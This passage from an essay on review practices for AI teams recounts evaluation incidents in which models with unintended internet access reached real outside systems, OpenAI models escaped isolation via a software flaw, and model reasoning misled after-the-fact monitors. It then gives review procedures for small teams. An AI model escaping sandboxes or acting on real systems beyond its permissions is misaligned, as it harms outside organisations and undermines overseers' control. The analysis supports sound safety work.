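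That August, Irregular would not say whether the fault had affected other clients (Martin, 2026, *Irregular, firm behind AI hacking incidents, won't say if there were more*). Google and OpenAI also turned out to have had incidents in Irregular's tests. By September, Irregular had confirmed that all four companies' disclosures were part of the same issue, according to Constantin (2026), in *One vendor, four AI labs, one issue, seven weeks apart*. This section counts the incidents as one failure because four clients of one supplier do not provide four separate tests of review.

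Anthropic listed several precautions that might have helped:

- validating every route to the internet before the tests began
- monitoring the logs while the tests ran
- reading transcripts or network logs more thoroughly afterwards

The most dependable check would have been to try contacting an outside address from a test machine, which would have shown what the machine could actually do. A reader could have compared the prompt with a plan for an isolated environment and found that they agreed, because both described what people intended. Either company, or the person who set up the machine, could have tried the connection, because the result would not depend on what they believed.

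Reading a sample of transcripts afterwards would have been much less likely to work. The three incidents involved six of the 141,006 runs, so someone who read 1,000 random runs would have had about a 4% chance of seeing any of the six. Checking network logs would have been more likely to work than reading a sample if the logs also showed harmless connections to the internet.

It is less clear how many environments a reviewer would have needed to check. *AI testing contracts need a retrospective right*, a commentary in SC Media, says Irregular traced the disclosures to an issue in one evaluation scenario. However, Anthropic said that each of its three incidents involved a different fictional scenario. One good check could have protected all the scenarios if they shared a faulty setting, but a reviewer would have had to test each one if they were configured separately.

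Irregular's chief executive, Dan Lahav, later attributed the incidents to human error and time pressure. According to Bloomberg's *Firm Tied to Some OpenAI, Anthropic AI Hacks Blames ‘Error’*, he said staff had not set up the isolation controls as intended, but he disclosed few technical details. He also said Irregular had fixed the problem the same day, presumably the day the company learned of it, since Anthropic's incidents were spread over several months.

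### What Anthropic's first review missed

Anthropic's own check of its records missed an incident. The company had used AI agents to search the transcripts quickly, and they missed a set from machines that also had internet access. Staff found this set in August while gathering material for METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI models. It contained a fourth incident, from January 2026, which Anthropic (2026) disclosed in a later assessment. SecurityWeek (2026) gives the same account of the discovery.

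Preparing for an outside reviewer exposed the gap before METR had reviewed anything. Anthropic then scanned about 481 million transcripts, had Claude examine the 9.2 million that looked most relevant, and found no further incidents of similar severity. It also agreed to give METR access to transcripts and employees for an initial eight weeks.

Anthropic also revised its explanation in the later assessment. In July it had called the incidents closer to operational failures, because the models' written reasoning described the real systems as part of a simulation. It now concluded that the models had disregarded considerable evidence to the contrary, and that it had relied too heavily on their written reasoning. Anthropic still believed that proper isolation would have prevented all four incidents. A correct network setting would have protected the outside organisations, but it would not have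 fixed the models' poor judgement.

Anthropic also tested whether its newer monitors would have caught the first three incidents. Monitors that could block actions as they happened reliably caught them. A set of AI monitors that read the models' reasoning afterwards would have missed one, because that reasoning led them to treat the environment as simulated. An author's explanation can prime a human reviewer in much the same way.

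Checking the settings also has limits. In the incident that prompted Anthropic's search, OpenAI's models escaped from an isolated environment through a previously unknown software vulnerability. A colleague could have confirmed that every setting was correct and still not have prevented the escape.

### How failures become public

No developer has confirmed that a competent second person examined and approved the faulty change in any of the five failures. The cases therefore do not show that proper independent review fails. They also do not show that it would have prevented the failures, because the developers' accounts of three cases leave open whether such a review took place. If xAI already required reviews in February 2025, the first Grok edit bypassed a review process and does not belong under "review absent".

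Published reports of failures make review look less effective than it is, because they tend to leave out the faults that reviewers catch. If reviewers catch a reversed sign before training, the team corrects it and has little reason to tell anyone. Suppose reviewers stop 60 of 100 dangerous faults and 5 of the other 40 become public. The published record will then show 5 faults that got past review and none of the 60 that reviewers stopped.

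Whether a failure becomes public also depends on who can see it and whether anyone looks for it. Grok's failures became known because users and journalists could see its replies. Anthropic found its incidents because it searched for them after OpenAI's disclosure, and the first two affected organisations it managed to reach had not detected anything. Other developers may have had similar faults and not searched for them.

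None of these cases comes from an independent company of ten people or fewer. The GPT-2 researchers were a small group, but they worked inside OpenAI. METR has more than ten people, though it is much smaller than the big AI laboratories, and it has published some of its own security problems. In May 2026 attackers probed its systems and tried to reach internal data through an access point METR had exposed by mistake. METR (2026) reported that the attempt failed and treated it as a near miss. A second person testing METR's systems from outside might have found the access point before the attackers did.

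Small teams rarely publish accounts of their AI failures. They have few users to notice a fault and may lose customers by admitting one. Many also keep too few records to reconstruct what happened. Their failures could differ from those of large developers. Grok's bad replies in July drew public attention within hours, but if a solo developer's chatbot gives one dangerous answer a week in private conversations, the fault could go unnoticed for months.

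## How a small AI team can review safety-relevant changes

A team with few users cannot rely on them to report a dangerous fault, so it has to arrange its own checks. In *General Principles of Software Validation*, the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) tells makers of medical-device software to base the amount of validation on the software's complexity and safety risk, whatever the size of the firm. The FDA calls self-validation "extremely difficult" and suggests hiring an outside contractor or using staff who took no part in the design but know enough to judge it. It adds that smaller firms may need to be creative in how they divide the work. This advice still stands because the FDA has replaced only a different section of the document.

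A small AI team could use the following procedure. Parts of it come from other industries' rules, and the rest is inference.

| Step | What supports it |
|---|---|
| 1. List safety-relevant changes in advance | UK aviation guidance on critical tasks; the entries for AI are inference |
| 2. Name a reviewer and a standby before work starts | The same guidance for the reviewer; hospital evidence for choosing an experienced one; inference for the standby |
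| 3. Find outside reviewers | US medical-device guidance, the payment-card standard and advice to small aviation companies |
| 4. If nobody is available, postpone the change, reduce its reach or restore the last reviewed version | Software-industry practice; the order is inference |
| 5. Self-verify only if waiting is more dangerous and the team can undo the change | Inference, and stricter than the aviation exception |
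| 6. Get deferred verification by a set time | Software-industry practice and nuclear rules; the deadline is inference |
| 7. Count the exceptions and treat repetition as a staffing fault | Nuclear rules for the count; inference for the response |

### Before the work starts

The list should cover files, settings, datasets and permissions. The CAA's *AMC2 145.A.48(c)(2) Performance of maintenance* advises aircraft maintenance companies to state which sources they use to identify critical tasks, such as accident reports and audit results. An AI team can likewise name published failures as a source for its list. The failures in the previous section suggest adding the code that assembles the prompt, any reorganisation of the reward code, and the network settings of supplier-configured test machines.

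FDA also warns that a seemingly small local change can affect the whole system. Authors who edit an unlisted file can add one line naming the other parts of the system that use it. If one of those parts is a safeguard, the edit needs a review too.

The team then names a reviewer and a standby for each listed change. Under the CAA's test, a shortage counts as unforeseen only if someone had assigned a suitable inspector. An author who starts looking for a reviewer an hour before a deadline will also tend to accept whoever is free. The standby needs the same preparation and access to the code as the reviewer.

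In the 2026 hospital trial, only experienced nurses gained from a second check. A team with one experienced engineer and one new one may therefore do better to have the new engineer write a dangerous change and the experienced one review it, although the new engineer will probably make more mistakes when writing it.

The engineer making the change also has to leave enough time for review. Google's *Speed of Code Reviews* gives reviewers at most one business day to respond. To get a response before a training run on Friday night, the engineer should send a reward-code edit by Thursday morning, and earlier if the reviewer is likely to ask for corrections. Google also recommends keeping changes to about 200 lines.

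### Reviewers from outside the team

*Addressing Auditing Independence in Small & Medium EASA Part 145 Organisation*, by the aviation training company Sofema Online, suggests that small maintenance companies audit each other. AI teams could review each other's individual changes in the same way. *Soloists*, a blog post by a Mozilla developer who often works alone, recommends trading reviews with people on similar projects and keeping the changes small, because reviewers doing a favour will not welcome 1,000 lines.

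| Outside reviewer | What they can check | Main limits |
|---|---|---|
| Another small team, in exchange | Code, tests and network rules | May be a competitor, or may go easy on a partner who will review their work next |
| A contractor | Anything within their expertise | Costs money, and may want to please a client |
| A trained non-specialist | Sample answers, written instructions and lists of permitted addresses | Cannot judge side effects in the code |

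Suppose an outsider needs ten hours to learn the system and one hour for each review. Reviewing the 20 dangerous changes a year in the earlier example would then take 30 hours in the first year and 20 in the next. In an exchange, the team would owe its partner about the same amount of time.

An outside reviewer should see only what the check requires. The team can give them read-only access to the change and the documents it depends on, replace users' conversations with invented ones, and close their account afterwards. A confidentiality agreement can't stop a competitor's reviewer from remembering a useful training method, so a partner in a different market is safer. But the review is useless if the team withholds something the reviewer needs, such as the raters' instructions in the earlier reward example.

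Before relying on outside reviewers, the team can test them on an old change with a known fault. Catching the fault is only weak evidence that they will catch others, but if they miss it, the team has good reason to look for someone else or provide more training.

A non-specialist can be a useful reviewer if the team chooses the questions well. An office manager who cannot program could read the raters' instructions, rank ten sample answers and compare that ranking with the scores. This would expose a reversed scale, but not a fault that appears only when two programs run at once. The record should state which questions the manager answered, so nobody later mistakes the check for a full review.

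### When nobody is available

A change is not urgent just because no reviewer is available. SwitchDin, a company that has adapted Google's review guide, lists several situations that are not emergencies, such as when it is night in the reviewers' time zone, or when it is the end of Friday and the developer wants to finish before the weekend. The team should normally postpone such changes.

Google's *Emergencies* reserves the fastest reviews for small changes, such as those that fix a bug significantly affecting users, close a major security hole, or let a major launch continue instead of rolling back. An AI team would do well to drop the launch exception for listed safety-relevant changes, since Google says that delaying a release by a week is not disastrous.

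If some of the work cannot wait, the team may be able to release it to a few users or run it on an isolated copy of the system. If a recent change has caused the problem, the team can restore the last reviewed version. Google's *Emergency Response* describes how a configuration change to the company's anti-abuse infrastructure made almost all of its public systems crash repeatedly. The engineer who released the change reversed it within five minutes and the systems began to recover, though some services took up to an hour.

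Google attributes this partly to luck, because the engineer happened to be watching the channels where colleagues were reporting problems. In another incident, engineers blocked access to a database as a test and could not reverse the change at first because nobody had tested the rollback procedure. A small team should therefore practise restoring an old version on a quiet day, with a second person checking that it works. Until then, it should treat a restoration by one person as an exception. Even Google, where engineers can prepare a rollback in seconds, normally requires someone to review it.

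Self-verification is the last resort. The aviation rules don't require waiting to be dangerous or the work to be reversible, but an aircraft engineer can usually reinspect a task against an approved manual, which AI developers rarely have. A rough test is to self-verify only if:

*h* × *t* > *p* × *H*

Here *h* is the harm from each hour of waiting, *t* is the number of hours until a reviewer is available, *p* is the chance that the change is still faulty after the author's check, and *H* is the harm a faulty change would do before someone corrected it.

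Suppose waiting does 2 units of harm an hour, a reviewer will be free in 10 hours, and a faulty change would do 200 units of harm. Waiting would do 20 units of harm. In the earlier invented example, 5% of changes are still faulty after the author's recheck, so releasing this one immediately would do 10 units of harm on average, which is less than waiting. But if the author is tired and the chance of a fault is 15%, releasing it would do 30 units on average, and the team should wait.

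The team has to estimate *h* for the safest way of waiting. If it can switch the service off without hurting anyone, *h* is close to zero and self-verification is not justified, however much harm the fault would do if the service kept running.

### Checking afterwards

Google's *Critique*, a chapter on the company's review software, explains that authors can force a change through in an emergency and have someone review it afterwards. Google asks for this later review to be more thorough than the hurried one. When a small team makes such an exception, it can name the later reviewer and set a deadline, such as the end of the next working day. The deadline should be earlier if harm from a fault would build up quickly.

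The team also has to decide what happens if the deadline passes. Automatically undoing the change is a poor choice if that would bring back the original fault. It is usually safer to have the affected part of the service switch off.

The team counts every exception, and someone other than the author of the change reads the count. Google advises a team to change its process if developers routinely submit late changes that get only a superficial review, and the same reasoning applies to changes that get no independent review. A team that makes 100 safety-relevant changes a year might allow three exceptions, since by the earlier arithmetic so few would probably add little risk. After a fourth, it would have to find another reviewer, pay for one or stop making that kind of change.

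The team should treat repeated exceptions as a staffing problem, because authors who expect blame may stop recording them. Declaring an emergency for convenience is not a staffing problem, so whoever reviews the exception count should ask why each change could not wait.

### How authors can verify their own work

Suppose a solo developer changes a training-data filter so that it removes dangerous instructions in Spanish as well as English. The developer could verify the change as follows:

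1. Take a break. The author of *Soloists* walks or does something else for 15 minutes, rereads the change, and then leaves it until the next day before a final review. In an emergency there may only be time for the short break.
2. Read the written specification before looking at the code. If it tells the filter to remove dangerous instructions "in any language", the developer has misread the task by adding only Spanish.
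3. Start from a clean copy. The filter may work on the developer's laptop only because an old word list is still there.
4. Write down the expected results before running anything. The developer could label 40 documents as "keep" or "remove" by reading them, and estimate how many of 10,000 the filter should remove. FDA likewise wants testers to define the expected outcome in advance.
5. Use a different method from the one used to write the change. FDA recommends that testers use different tools from coders. Having written a search pattern, the developer could read 50 Spanish documents that survived it. If the developer expected to remove about 200 documents and the filter removed 12, something is wrong even if every line looks right.
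6. Ask an AI reviewer in a fresh session. The developer should decide beforehand how many times to run the review, and answer every objection in writing.
7. Keep a record of the results, any objections the author dismissed, and the reason nobody else could do the check.

*Soloists* adds useful questions, such as how the code can fail, whether anyone would notice, and whether the developer could quickly withdraw the change. The method is one developer's habit, and there are no measurements of how many faults it catches. The post also says that self-review is "definitely not" a substitute for another person, and that for some projects there is no substitute.

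The record should contain evidence as well as ticked boxes. *Checklists*, a lesson for people who lead research-software teams, distinguishes a claim such as "we use code review" from evidence that someone can check. It recommends pasting in the test output or a link to the test run, because contributors increasingly let language models fill in checklists for tests that nobody has run.

### Repository rules and emergency access

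AWS's *Perform peer review for code changes* explains that most version control systems can require a peer review before anyone merges a change into a chosen branch. A developer uploads the change to a separate branch and requests a merge, which the software blocks until someone else approves it.

A small team needs a few settings to make this work for its listed changes:

- Protect every branch that the team uses to train or run a public model. Experimental branches can stay open, as in one of SLSA's examples.
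- Require approval from someone other than the author, and cancel it if the author edits the change again.
- Apply the rule to administrators as well.
- Keep prompts, thresholds and network settings in the repository. If someone can edit the live prompt through a web page, the review rule doesn't cover it.

Reviewers also need to see what they are approving. SLSA requires the software to show text changes in readable form, and recommends giving reviewers a way to understand changes to other files. A reviewer cannot read a million training documents, so the author might attach counts by source and language and a random sample of the documents added and removed.

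An engineer working alone needs some way to bypass the review rule to repair a dangerous fault, but a rule that an administrator can bypass silently offers little protection against deliberate harm. A separate emergency account is a reasonable compromise. Opening it notifies everyone on the team and one person outside it, and the access ends after an hour. A log records who used the account, when, why and for which revision.

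The person using the account must not be able to alter this log. In a very small team, the only administrator may control every internal system, so the simplest protection is to email a copy of the log to an outside reviewer. SLSA recommends that permanently removing material from a repository's history require both an administrator and at least one other trusted person. A team could use the same rule for deleting emergency logs or permanently turning off the review requirement.

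### Working in pairs

In pair programming, two people write a change together at one screen. Organisations disagree on whether this counts as a review. Google treats code as reviewed if the author wrote it with someone qualified to review it. AWS also accepts pairing as peer review, but notes that some companies need more proof. MIT Libraries' *Pair programming* describes pairing as a poor way to get approval for a change.

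When two people write a change together, each can catch the other's slips and object to a harmful edit. Pairing is less effective against misunderstandings, because the two may come to share them as they talk. Both people also wrote the change, so neither can verify it independently in the strict sense.

A team of two could recover some independence by having one partner write the expected results from the specification before the pairing session. Afterwards, that partner would check the change alone, against those results. For the most dangerous changes, someone outside the pair should still do the check.

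Pairing also doesn't automatically leave a record. *Four Eyes Without Pull Requests*, from the newsletter a4al6a, proposes naming both people in a line attached to each change and having software reject changes without a second name. Anyone can type a colleague's name, so it also proposes a quarterly audit. Someone other than the team's lead interviews both people separately about a sample of changes, asking what each change was for, what alternatives they considered and what they would now do differently. If two or more engineers cannot remember changes that carry their names, the team has to improve its process.

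The sample is 10% of the quarter's changes or 20 changes, whichever is greater, up to 50. A team that makes 25 changes a quarter would have to examine 20 of them and hold 40 interviews. A team of three could reasonably ask an exchange partner to examine five of the listed changes instead. According to the newsletter, some regulations, including FDA rules for medical device software, require separate approval by someone outside the pair.

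### Teams of one to ten

The CAA's *GM 145.A.10 Scope* lets aircraft maintenance companies with only one employee use alternatives to some of the usual arrangements. Its reasoning is that light aircraft need fewer resources and simpler procedures than a large organisation provides. Solo AI developers cannot easily make the same argument, because a chatbot that one person built may reach as many people as a large company's.

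A solo developer should have an outside reviewer and a backup before running anything that could do serious harm. Booking a fixed review day every two weeks would let the developer plan changes around it. The developer should also show someone else how to switch the service off. If no reviewer is available, the developer can still work on changes that could not do serious harm.

In a team of two, one person can build the safeguards and the other can review them. EASA's *Annex II to ED Decision 2020/002/R* (2020) uses a similar division for two-person maintenance companies, where one person certifies the work so that the other remains independent as quality auditor. The disadvantage is that only one person then knows how to repair the safeguards quickly.

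Adding a third person to a two-person team makes reviewer shortages much rarer. If each colleague is unavailable on 15% of 230 working days, and their absences are unrelated, an author with one colleague has no reviewer on about 35 days a year. With two colleagues, this falls to about 5 days. Adding an outsider who can be reached half the time would halve both figures. The team can avoid most of the remaining shortages by not scheduling listed changes for days when only one person is working.

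A team of four to ten should rarely need an exception, and can have the repository enforce two-party review for every listed change. It should still give each change one named reviewer, because people may assume someone else will look closely. Google has found that the first reviewer's approval matters most and that further reviewers add less than one might think. The team should also rotate reviewers so that two friends do not approve all of each other's work. A reviewer with no stake in the deadline should be able to stop a release.

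The CAA's *Appendix VIII to AMC M.A.616* allows organisations with fewer than ten maintenance staff to review their own procedures without an independent quality system. This allowance, which may appeal to a team of this size, covers only how the organisation checks its procedures as a whole, and a second person must still inspect a critical task.

### A failing filter on a Friday night

Suppose a three-person company runs a chatbot that answers health questions for patients at a group of clinics and passes urgent messages to a night nurse. A supplier's refusal classifier scores each question, and the chatbot refuses those that ask for help harming someone.

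At 9 p.m. on a Friday, the supplier renames the field that holds the score. The company's code treats the missing score as zero and lets every question through to the model. At 9.40, the only engineer on duty gets an alert that the filter has stopped blocking anything. The assigned reviewer has fallen ill and does not answer the phone. The outside standby does not answer either, and the third member of the team is on leave without a computer.

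The service receives about 20 dangerous questions a day and 30 urgent messages over a typical weekend. The engineer compares five choices.

| Choice | What would happen by 9 a.m. on Monday | Decision |
|---|---|---|
| Leave the service running | About 49 dangerous questions would reach the model unscreened | Rejected |
| Restore the last reviewed version | The same, because the old version looks for the same missing field | Rejected |
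| Switch everything off | No dangerous answers, but about 30 urgent messages would not reach the nurse | Done immediately, while the engineer looks for something better |
| Make the code read the renamed field | Full service, if the new scores have the same meaning as the old ones | Left for Monday, because the engineer would have to guess |
| Refuse every question that has no score | No answers from the model, while urgent messages go through by their separate route | Chosen |

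The engineer switches the service off at 9.43 with a control that a colleague tested in August, then phones the nurse. The clinics' recorded phone message sends patients to the chatbot, and nobody can change it before Monday, so leaving everything off would also be dangerous. The chosen change is a single line, and the engineer can undo it by switching the service off again.

With the service off, the engineer has time for a proper self-verification. It includes a 15-minute walk, a test in a clean copy and an AI review in a fresh session. At 10.50 the engineer uses the emergency account to release the change, and both colleagues and the outside standby receive the log. The engineer's record reads:

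| Item | Entry |
|---|---|
| Fault | From 9 p.m. the code found no score and let every question through |
| Reviewers tried | Reviewer called at 9.45 and 10.00, standby at 9.50 and 10.05; third colleague on leave |
| Reason for not waiting | Patients cannot send urgent messages to the nurse while the service is off |
| Change | Refuse any question that has no score |
| Expected results, written at 10.10 | Refuse ten questions without scores; treat ten questions with old-style scores as before; deliver two urgent messages |
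| Actual results | All 22 as expected; output attached |
| AI reviewer | Asked whether any other program sends questions to the model. Answer: no |
| How to undo it | Switch the service off |
| Deferred verification | The assigned reviewer, or the standby, by 11 a.m. on Monday; otherwise the service goes off and the clinics change their phone message |

The assigned reviewer has recovered by Monday morning. Before opening the engineer's record, the reviewer reads the supplier's notice and lists every route by which a question can reach the model. The reviewer finds that the clinics' phone app uses an older program, which the engineer had forgotten and which still treats a missing score as safe. The AI reviewer's question on Friday was the right one, but the engineer had answered it from memory.

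The app handles a tenth of the questions, so about five dangerous ones probably reached the model over the weekend. The reviewer switches off the app's access to the model, and the two engineers search its logs for harmful answers so that they can warn the clinics. They then confirm with the supplier that the scores still mean the same thing. One engineer writes the full fix for both programs, and the other verifies it before release.

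The team records one exception. It adds a second outside standby, puts the older program on its list, and builds a control that stops all the model's answers but still delivers urgent messages. Both engineers test the control.

Supporters of the absolute rule would have made the same decision at 9.43, but at 10.50 they would have kept the chatbot off until a second person had checked the change. That would have stopped the five dangerous questions from reaching the model, but also about 30 urgent messages from reaching the nurse. Supporters of the rule could also object, as with the clinic's appointment system earlier, that there should have been a backup. With the new control, an engineer alone on another Friday could obey the absolute rule and still get the messages through.
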